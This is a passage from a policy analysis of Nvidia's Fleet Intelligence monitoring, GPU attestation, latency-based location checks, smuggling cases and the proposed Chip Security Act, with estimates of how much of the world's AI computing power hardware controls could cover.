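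The operator sees the results on a website that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change.

These data are more informative than a power reading alone, though they don't identify the program that a GPU is running. If thousands of GPUs showed high utilization and heavy network traffic for weeks, the most likely explanation would be a large training run.

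A dishonest operator could easily hide such a run. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists settings that turn off attestation, leave whole categories of data out of the reports or disable individual monitoring components. One of its examples disables the component that profiles GPU activity. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the operator can also stop all reports with a single "unenroll" command, which deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers.

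The agent is read-only, so it can't change the settings of the GPU or the server. Anyone can check this, because Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under an open-source license. The published code would also help an operator write a version that reported false temperatures or utilization.

### One integrity check from start to finish

Attestation is harder to falsify. By default, the service checks each supported GPU once a day, and the operator can also start a check on demand:

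1. The agent obtains a fresh random number from Nvidia's servers.
2. Through the GPU's driver, the agent requests measurements of the firmware that the GPU is running.
3. The GPU signs the measurements together with the random number and supplies its certificate.
4. This evidence goes over an encrypted connection to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
5. NRAS checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces whenever it builds a new version of the firmware.
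6. NRAS returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the operator sees it in the machine's Status tab.

Other companies' services also use NRAS, and their documents show more of the result. Intel (2026) prints a sample from its own attestation service, which forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to NRAS. For the first GPU, a Blackwell, the result includes these entries:

| What NRAS checked | Result |
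|---|---|
| The GPU's certificate | Valid and not revoked |
| The random number | Matches the one sent |
| The signature on the evidence | Verified |
| GPU firmware, version 97.00.D9.00.35 | Matches Nvidia's reference values |
| Driver, version 590.48.01 | Matches Nvidia's reference values |
| Debugging functions | Disabled |

The result also includes an identity number for the GPU, which an auditor could compare with a sales record. It does not include the GPU's location or owner.

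Intel can also run the comparison on its own servers instead of sending the evidence to NRAS. Its local checker needs the reference values and each certificate's status from Nvidia, so Nvidia still decides which firmware counts as genuine.

### Why Hopper GPUs aren't included

Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it can't attest them. According to Nvidia's *DEB Installation*, attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs with confidential computing turned off. Confidential computing encrypts a customer's data so that the company running the server can't read it.

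Intel's service accepts evidence from the H100 and H200 in confidential-computing mode and has NRAS verify it, so Hopper GPUs can sign measurements. The gap is therefore in Fleet Intelligence, which runs its checks outside that mode. Nvidia may be able to close the gap with software, but the public documents don't show whether it can. In December 2025, an Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than earlier chips and that Nvidia was examining options for Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

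Until that changes, a regulator has to trust the operator not to falsify a Hopper GPU's inventory record. The agent can report that a server contains eight H100s, but without signed evidence, the operator could fake that report by copying the details of eight GPUs it had already sold.

### How the service bypasses the HMC

Nvidia's *Architecture* shows monitoring data passing from the GPU to its driver, then through two Nvidia software tools, NVML and DCGM, to the agent. The HMC and the host BMC don't appear on this path. Attestation evidence takes a similar route, since Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation tool describes collecting GPU evidence through NVML as well.

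This weakens the case for the baseboard's controller as the main enforcement point. Attestation depends mainly on the secret key inside each GPU. The agent only carries messages, so a dishonest operator who rewrote it could block the evidence but couldn't forge a passing result. The same would be true of the HMC if it carried the messages instead.

Going through the operating system also spares Nvidia much of the trouble with server makers described earlier. The agent works whether or not Dell's or Cisco's host BMC forwards requests to the HMC, and whether or not a cloud company has replaced the management module in a Vera Rubin tray. The same agent runs on an eight-GPU server and on a compute tray, and the operator can install it with an ordinary package command.

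However, anyone with administrator rights on the operating system can remove the agent just as easily. Some cloud providers rent out whole servers, and their tenants can then have those rights. A provider that wanted to comply with Nvidia's requirement would have to rely on those tenants to leave the agent running. An HMC-based service wouldn't have this problem, though it would still depend on the provider's management network.

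Nvidia's choice of an agent for Fleet Intelligence is only limited evidence that the HMC is unnecessary. Nvidia designed the service for customers who wanted to monitor their own machines and so had no reason to remove the agent. A service for uncooperative operators might need a different design.

### Estimating location from network delay

According to the Reuters report, the location feature measures how long messages take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers. The method works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. A reply has to make the journey in both directions, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives an upper limit on the distance:

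maximum distance = 200 km × *t* / 2

If the reply takes 8 milliseconds (ms), the message had at most 4 ms to reach the chip, so the chip is within 800 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, this would rule out China. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 ms. An 8 ms reply wouldn't rule out Malaysia or much of Sumatra.

Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with a long chain of radio links could exceed the fiber limit. A cautious regulator would therefore use 1,200 km as the maximum distance for an 8 ms reply, which still rules out Hainan.

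Most replies take longer than the minimum. Cables don't run in straight lines, routers add delays, and the GPU needs time to produce its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A chip in Singapore with a slow connection might take 30 ms to answer, which would put it anywhere within 3,000 km. That result doesn't rule out smuggling, but it isn't evidence of it either.

An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't remove the travel time, so the chip can look farther from the server than it is but not nearer. The server's position therefore matters. If the only server were in Tokyo, about 2,900 km from Shenzhen and 5,300 km from Singapore, an operator in Shenzhen could hold back each reply for 24 ms to make the chip look as far away as Singapore. With a server in Singapore, this would fail because the operator would have to make the reply faster.

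Checking that a chip hasn't crossed a nearby border can require a server very close to the chip. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.4 ms to show that a chip there wasn't across the border. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km) and needs only a software update. To guarantee that a chip is within 80 km, the round trip must take no more than 0.8 ms, including the time the chip takes to respond. Estimates based on typical network speeds could be equally precise with fewer servers, but an operator could distort them by adding different delays to different replies.

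The calculation also works only if the GPU itself sends the reply. Otherwise, an operator could put a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the timed messages while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. A signature from the GPU alone doesn't solve this, because the computer in Singapore could forward a request to Shenzhen and return the signed evidence a moment later. The server has to time the same exchange that the GPU signs. Forwarding the request would then add at least 26 ms, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

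Signing can be slow compared with these times, so the GPU and the server could agree on a secret beforehand. The GPU could then answer the timed message with a quick calculation that uses the secret, and sign a record of the exchange afterward. Putting the timed reply in the chip maker's firmware, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, would make it easier to keep this calculation inside the GPU.

It is unclear how closely Fleet Intelligence follows this design. The Reuters report links the location feature to the GPUs' confidential-computing capabilities, which suggests that the feature uses signed evidence in some way. But an Nvidia official described the feature's accuracy as similar to that of other internet-based services, which is a weaker standard than a strict distance limit. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that the product has location fields, including one for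 "compute zones". Operators create these groups of machines and assign machines to them, so some of the locations in the service could be what the operator entered. An auditor would need to know which locations came from timed replies.

### The "no kill switch" statement

Nvidia has repeatedly denied that its GPUs contain hidden controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...". Nvidia was responding to suggestions that exported chips should have a kill switch, a function that lets someone disable them remotely. It argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Nvidia repeated the denial in its December announcement of the monitoring software and added that the GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". By then, China's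 cybersecurity regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors.

The statement is consistent with how Fleet Intelligence works. The agent estimates location in software rather than with a tracking device in the chip, and it can't turn a GPU off, which outsiders can confirm from the source code. They can't inspect the GPU's firmware as easily, so they mostly have to trust Nvidia about that.

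The denial also covers only what the GPUs contain now. Nvidia could still release firmware that adds a restriction, much as it once sold GPUs with a mining limiter. It announced that limiter openly, and in August 2025 it objected partly to secrecy, writing that "there is no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor". An openly announced license check might not count as a back door, although it could still work as a kill switch.

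Nvidia's security argument is a good one against a shutdown command, which would make flaws like those in the HMC much more damaging. It is weaker against a function that only reports location, because an attacker who took over that function couldn't use it to stop the GPUs.

### What would make the service mandatory

Nvidia can make the service mandatory through its contracts, without changing the hardware. It can refuse to sell GPUs to companies that don't use the service or withhold official partner status from them. This seems to work on companies that want to keep buying. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that also sells servers in Malaysia. The executive said the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval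 for GPUs.

The November requirement leaves out US companies and foreign operators that aren't neoclouds. Nvidia could extend it to them through its terms of sale, or Congress could do so. Large cloud companies, especially those that design competing chips, might resist sending a supplier minute-by-minute data about their machines. They might more readily accept a requirement that covered only identity and location.

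A contract doesn't stop anyone from turning off the agent, so Nvidia would also have to notice when reports were missing. Suppose a neocloud bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 9,000. Nvidia could ask about the other 1,000 only if it knew who had bought them, which is harder when GPUs pass through server makers and resellers. The neocloud might have a good explanation, such as faulty machines or a data center that wasn't running yet. Someone would then have to visit to check, and Nvidia plans to keep inspecting customers' sites. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop smuggling alone.

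### What would make it restrictive

A failed check today changes what the operator sees on a website, but the GPU keeps running. Nvidia does have one indirect way to penalize a GPU that it knows smugglers have taken, which is to revoke the GPU's certificate. This wouldn't require new firmware. The sample result from Intel's service includes whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate, so the GPU would presumably fail attestation wherever it was. That would matter only to owners whose customers require attestation.

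To slow or stop the GPU itself, Nvidia would have to connect the result of the check to the GPU's firmware or driver. NRAS already issues its results as signed tokens, which software can verify automatically. A token could serve as a license if the GPU's firmware required a new one every 30 days and reduced the GPU's speed when the old one expired. The firmware would need protected storage for the token and a reliable clock that the operator couldn't set back.

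Nvidia could put this code in GPUs before selling them, but operators of GPUs already in use could refuse the new firmware or driver.

A restrictive service would also have to be much more reliable. Intel warns that its attestation requests fail when NRAS is slow or unavailable, and advises developers to retry them. These failures are a minor inconvenience when the result only goes into a report. If GPUs needed the result to keep running, a long outage at Nvidia could slow data centers around the world, and isolated sites would need another way to receive their licenses. A grace period of a few weeks would protect honest operators from most outages, but it would also let a smuggled GPU run at full speed until the period ended.

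## How much of the installed base Nvidia could reach

Nvidia's chips provide a little under two thirds of the world's AI computing power, so an Nvidia update could cover no more than that. On the rough estimate below, an update to the management controllers on its hardware would reach about 40% of the world's AI computing power if operators cooperated and about 2% if they didn't. Smuggled machines account for perhaps 3% of the world total, and their operators have the most reason to refuse an update.

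### Each chip maker's share

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that these ratios are based on chip specifications and that real performance can differ.

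Adding up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 gives a world total of 18.1 million H100e:

| Chips | Millions of H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100 and A800) | 0.32 | 2% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800 and H20) | 4.65 | 26% |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 6.41 | 35% |
| Google TPU | 3.10 | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.88 | 10% |
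| AMD Instinct | 1.02 | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.71 | 4% |

Nvidia's share is therefore 63%. Nvidia's figures stop in late October 2025 and AMD's in September, while Amazon's and Huawei's run to the end of the year, which makes Nvidia's share look slightly too small.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Nvidia's share would be 66% if Amazon's true total were half the estimate, and 57% if it were double. Huang has disclosed sales of four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Huang's numbers raises Nvidia's share to about 65%.

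The data leave out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI thinks provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. They also count chips sold rather than chips running. Epoch AI separately estimated sales of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months. The other four million would mostly be the newest chips, so NVL72 racks probably made up a smaller share of working machines than of sales.

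### Boards, cards and racks

Epoch AI doesn't separate HGX baseboards from PCIe cards, which are single GPUs that plug into an ordinary server without an HGX baseboard. So the estimate here assumes that PCIe cards make up 10% of the computing power of the Ampere and Hopper generations.

The evidence is better for NVL72 racks, which Epoch AI calls the overwhelmingly popular form of Blackwell. Nvidia said in spring 2025 that the largest cloud companies were deploying almost 1,000 of the racks per week. At $2 million to $3 million each, that would be $26 billion to $39 billion per quarter, or 63% to 95% of the $41 billion in revenue from Nvidia's whole data center business in the following quarter. The estimate assumes that the racks hold 80% of Blackwell's computing power and that eight-GPU HGX boards hold the rest.

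### The estimate

For each group of machines, the coverage is a product of four numbers:

coverage = *s* × *c* × *u* × *i*

Here *s* is the group's share of the world's computing power, *c* is the fraction with a management controller that runs Nvidia's code, *u* is the fraction of those that could take a suitable update, and *i* is the fraction whose operators would install it. Total coverage is the sum over all groups.

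An update is suitable here if it lets a remote party check a GPU's identity and location. An update that restricted the GPU would also need protected storage for a license, so *u* would be lower.

The values of *c*, *u* and *i* are assumptions. Nvidia's public guides and security notices describe an HMC on Hopper and later boards, so *c* is 1 for those boards and 0 for PCIe cards and Ampere boards. The value of *u* is 0.9 for Blackwell but 0.5 for Hopper, because Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, can't yet attest Hopper GPUs. For *i*, the assumption is that cooperative operators install the update on 90% of their machines and uncooperative ones on 5%, mostly by accident or through automated updates.

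| Group | *s* | *c* | *u* | Covered if operators cooperate | Covered if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia PCIe cards | 2.7% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| HGX, Ampere | 1.6% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| HGX, Hopper | 23.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| HGX, Blackwell | 7.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| NVL72-class racks | 28.4% | 1 | 0.9 | 23.0% | 1.3% |
| Other companies' chips | 37.1% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
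| **World** | **100%** | | | **39%** | **2%** |

For HGX Hopper boards with cooperative operators, for example, the calculation is 23.1% × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 10.4%.

The result depends much more on the operators than on the hardware. Putting the control in the GPU's firmware instead of the HMC would add the PCIe cards and Ampere boards, which are only 4% of the total. Among the technical assumptions, the one about Hopper matters most. Cooperative coverage would fall to 29% if no Hopper board could take the update and rise to 47% if 90% could. Doubling the share of PCIe cards changes the result by only about one percentage point.

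A limit on the size of NVLink groups would apply only to the racks, so under the same assumptions it would cover 23% of the world's computing power.

Real operators are a mixture of the two kinds. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google's and Amazon's own chips account for about 28 percentage points of that. The other 43 are part of the 69 points that Nvidia and AMD supply, so these five companies probably own a little over 60% of Nvidia's installed computing power. Suppose they own 60% and update 90% of it, other legitimate operators own 35% and update 60% of it, and smugglers' customers own 5% and update almost none. Coverage would then be about 33%.

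All of these numbers are far above what Nvidia covers today. If the 100,000 or so GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence were all Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or around 1% of what chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

### New racks and rival chips

Coverage has risen as racks have replaced older boards as the largest group. At the end of 2024, Hopper boards provided about half of the world's AI computing power and NVL72-class racks about 6%, but ten months later the racks provided more than the Hopper boards.

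A Voronoi chart puts shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If that growth continued through 2026, chip makers would sell another 33 million H100e that year, more than they had sold in all previous years combined.

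| Date | Nvidia's share | NVL72-class racks | HGX, Hopper | Coverage if operators cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 68% | 6% | 50% | 29% |
| Late October 2025 | 63% | 28% | 23% | 39% |
| End of 2025 | 65% | 33% | 20% | 42% |
| End of 2026, if Nvidia sells 65% of new computing power | 65% | 45% | 8% | 49% |
| End of 2026, if Nvidia sells 50% | 56% | 37% | 8% | 41% |

The last two rows are projections that use the same values of *c*, *u* and *i* and assume that 80% of Nvidia's new computing power is still in racks. The projections would be too high if cloud companies left the HMC out of their Vera Rubin trays.

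Coverage stays level if Nvidia's share of new sales is a little over 50%. A higher share raises coverage because Nvidia's new machines are easier to reach than its old ones. At a lower share, the growth of other companies' chips outweighs that improvement and coverage falls.

Google's chips are the biggest threat to Nvidia's share so far. Broadcom, which produces them for Google, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to about two million H100e, or roughly 800,000 chips, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. If the whole market followed the trend above, that was roughly a quarter of the computing power sold in those months, compared with 22% at the end of 2025, so the doubling mostly kept pace with a fast-growing market. One quarter is too little evidence to tell which of the two projections is closer.

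Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's own chips. Controls on Nvidia hardware would therefore constrain the largest owner least. A government that wanted to cover Google's chips would have to deal with Google, which designs them and runs most of them, so Google would be checking its own machines.

### How much computing power smugglers have diverted

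Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China through 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which sets the low end of the range. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's total but roughly a third of China's.

Worldwide coverage is a poor guide to export enforcement because most of the machines that an update could reach are in the United States, where nobody needs to check whether they have been smuggled. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

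### Where the machines left the legal supply chain

The largest criminal smuggling case so far involves complete servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges over a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia (Fortune, 2026). They accuse Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw of planning it. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the case doesn't name Supermicro itself.

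Epoch AI found that H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy around 71,000 GPUs, though the true number depends on which models the servers contained. According to prosecutors, Nvidia had sold its parts and Supermicro had built the servers before anything illegal happened. They say the servers were diverted at the next step, the sale to an apparent buyer in Southeast Asia that was not the real buyer.

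Other Justice Department cases involve smaller amounts. Quartz (2026) lists one concerning $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and another concerning GPUs that went through Malaysia and Thailand.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for diverted chips in public records instead. In a September 2026 report, C4ADS (2026) describes three routes:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials.
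- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company with an opaque ownership structure, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The shipments were worth an average of $268,000, close to the $270,000 that SemiAnalysis gave for an eight-GPU H100 server in 2023. Many may have been single servers, but a box of loose cards could be worth the same. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. The amounts support this, since its first two routes total about $15 million, or 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports.

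Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify, because investigators haven't established how many of its chips went to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

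Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could still buy chips because US export rules don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. Nvidia's refusal to sell therefore failed at the server maker, which Nvidia doesn't control.

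Some of the machines that worry lawmakers were rented without being moved. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented 32 GB200 racks from an Indonesian company. This was legal at the time. In November 2026, the US government banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they couldn't buy, and began requiring licenses for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

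| Case | Product | Where the legal supply chain failed |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro indictment | Complete servers | At the buyer, allegedly a sham company |
| University purchases | GPUs within larger contracts | Before the final sale in China |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | GPUs, possibly in servers | When traders re-exported them |
| Megaspeed | Nvidia hardware from several suppliers | Under investigation |
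| INF Tech | 32 NVL72 racks | Nowhere, because the racks stayed in Indonesia |

The table suggests that different controls would suit different cases. A location check could have flagged Supermicro's servers once they were running in China, if they still responded to it. It would not have flagged INF Tech's racks, because they were where the records listed them. Finding a Chinese tenant requires the Indonesian company's customer records.

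The cases also include both old and new hardware. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found A100, A800, H100 and H800 GPUs in them. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* relays a Financial Times investigation that found newer B200s for sale, along with racks that sellers had already assembled. Those racks weren't necessarily NVL72s, and INF Tech's are the only clear NVL72s in these cases.

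### Huang's denial and testimony

Nvidia's public position on smuggling changed over these 18 months. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that Nvidia's AI chips were being diverted. When the Financial Times asked about the B200s, the company gave a similar answer and added that building data centers from smuggled products made no sense.

In March 2026, days after the Supermicro charges, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether the Nvidia CEO's remarks about smuggling had misled officials who were deciding on export licenses (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

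On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). But he also defended his earlier remarks, saying "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

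The two positions can both be true in a narrow sense, since Huang could have lacked evidence in May 2025 and found some later. The timing leaves some doubt, because Huang testified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, to having probably learned around 2025 that smuggling was possible, which could be before or after the denial. Huang didn't tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed. In the written statement, Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and said Nvidia was still investigating.

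The word "computers" in the testimony matters for hardware controls because a smuggled server still contains the HMC, the host BMC and whatever firmware the server maker installed, while a loose PCIe card carries only the GPU's own firmware.

### Coverage of the diverted machines

The same formula gives much lower coverage for smuggled machines. If half of their computing power is on Hopper boards and half on Blackwell systems, and 5% of their operators install the update, coverage would be 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 3.5%. The update would reach about 23,000 of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate.

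Even 5% may be too high. Nvidia has said that it "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware. This policy makes smuggled machines less attractive, but it also cuts them off from updates. Nvidia could make an exception for updates that contained a location check, but buyers of smuggled machines might be suspicious if those were the only updates available.

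Cooperative operators can still help find smuggled machines by elimination. Suppose all of Nvidia's GPUs could report, 5% of them were smuggled, and none of the smuggled ones reported. If 90% of the legitimate ones reported, about one in three of the silent GPUs would be smuggled. If only 60% did, about one in nine would be, and investigators would have a much longer list of honest companies to visit. They would also need sales records linking each silent GPU to its last known buyer, and in a case like Megaspeed's those records might lead to a different Nvidia customer.

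A control built into the firmware at the factory wouldn't need to be installed later. If Nvidia put one in everything it shipped from January 2027, kept 65% of new sales, and the market's growth trend continued, those machines would hold about 39% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. This matches the retrofit estimate for late 2025, but it doesn't depend on operators agreeing to an update. Smuggled servers like those in the Supermicro case would also have the control, although their new owners could try to remove it.

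Buyers could also use older machines without the control. Costello found export-controlled GPUs in Chinese military procurement records years after the first restrictions, so there is already a market for hardware that American AI companies are replacing.

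## What the proposed Chip Security Act would require

Owners of smuggled machines have little reason to accept new controls. Companies that resell old servers also have little reason to add them, but a law could change that. The main proposal in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips and computers that contain them to have a "chip security mechanism", which is a way to verify that nobody has illegally diverted the product. The definition is so broad that some companies could comply without changing hardware or firmware.

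### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 defense bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including the Democrat Bill Foster. Senator Tom Cotton leads the effort in the Senate, according to a Huizenga press release copied by Capitol Releases. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, that would have added the Act to that year's defense bill, but the Act was still a separate bill the following spring. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

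The annual defense bill attracts sponsors of smaller bills because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Huizenga again proposed adding the Act to it in June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House didn't adopt the amendment. The Rules Committee decides which amendments can reach the floor, and the only one on its July list that Huizenga led concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and the United Kingdom. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

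The Senate's defense bill offered the Chip Security Act another route into law. In mid-July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the bill was set to include the Act and two other export control bills. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill the same week because of the war in Iran. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate hadn't passed one.

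The Act's chances improved in December. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. The final text had not yet appeared, and negotiators may have changed the June wording. Congress still has to pass the defense bill and send it to the president.

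The Act has become less demanding over time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the first two versions, and the June amendment shows a further change:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms on exports | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
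| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

The March version of the bill would have required the Commerce Department to apply the main requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to apply it only as far as its own recommendations to Congress supported. If Commerce recommended only audits, the rule could be limited to audits.

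### What counts as a mechanism

The June amendment covers chips and computers that are in certain categories of the US export control list and meant for data centers. It also mentions electronic assemblies and components. A single GPU, an HGX baseboard, a complete server and a compute tray could therefore all be covered.

A company could secure them in four ways:

| Mechanism | What the hardware needs | Who could provide it |
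|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site | Nothing new | The seller, the operator or an outside auditor |
| Periodic statements that every product is accounted for | Nothing new | A US company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable |
| Location checks that exchange messages with a trusted server | Secure software or firmware | Probably the chip's designer |
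| Another method that Commerce finds convincing | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

The statements in the second row, which the amendment calls "attestations", are promises by companies rather than signed messages from a GPU. A US company making these promises would have to satisfy Commerce that it keeps secure control of the products, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this for its own data center in Malaysia, but a server maker that had sold its machines to a Malaysian operator probably couldn't.

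The third row is closest to the delay-based checks that researchers have proposed and that Nvidia has reportedly built. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service is an obvious candidate, but an operator can turn off its agent, so Commerce would have to decide whether the service was secure enough. The service also can't attest Hopper GPUs, and the amendment calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. If signed location checks aren't feasible for Hopper on that day, sellers could argue that Commerce can demand only audits for those machines.

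Nothing in the list requires a management controller, so the Act would create demand for Nvidia's software but would not require enforcement through the HGX baseboard.

### Who would have to comply

The June amendment directs Commerce to require that the products have a mechanism, but it leaves open whether Nvidia, the server maker or the exporter must provide it. Commerce would have to ask the public for views on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement" when it proposed its rules.

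The exporter is the most natural choice, because the requirement takes effect when a product moves or changes hands. An exporter can refuse to ship a server without a mechanism, and it already has to follow the other export rules. But the exporter may be a distributor that can't write firmware or inspect an overseas data center. It would need Nvidia's software or an auditor, which it could require in its contracts.

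Commerce could instead put the duty on Nvidia as the designer of the GPUs. This would simplify location checks, because one company would supply the same software for servers from Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers. It would work less well for audits, since Nvidia may not know which operator ultimately received each server.

Under one clause of the amendment, Commerce doesn't have to apply the requirement to a company that fabricates covered products without also designing them. Commerce therefore wouldn't have to cover TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, though the clause doesn't forbid it. The clause doesn't apply to Nvidia, which designs its products. Its effect on companies that build servers is less clear, because "fabricate" usually refers to making chips but the covered products include computers. A contractor that assembled compute trays to Nvidia's design could argue that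 it only fabricates them. Dell would find that harder to argue about a server it designed itself. If Commerce accepted the contractor's argument, Nvidia would take on more of the legal duty as it does more of the design work.

Commerce may keep a record of each exported product's location and current user, and may require information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the product. Nvidia, the server maker and the exporter could all have to contribute, regardless of which of them had to provide the mechanism.

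The amendment also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. For example, a large American cloud company might only have to account for its machines, while a new local provider in the same city might have to accept location checks. Commerce would have to explain how the rules work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

A company that broke the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. The company would face the penalties, but the GPU would keep running.

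### What the requirement leaves out

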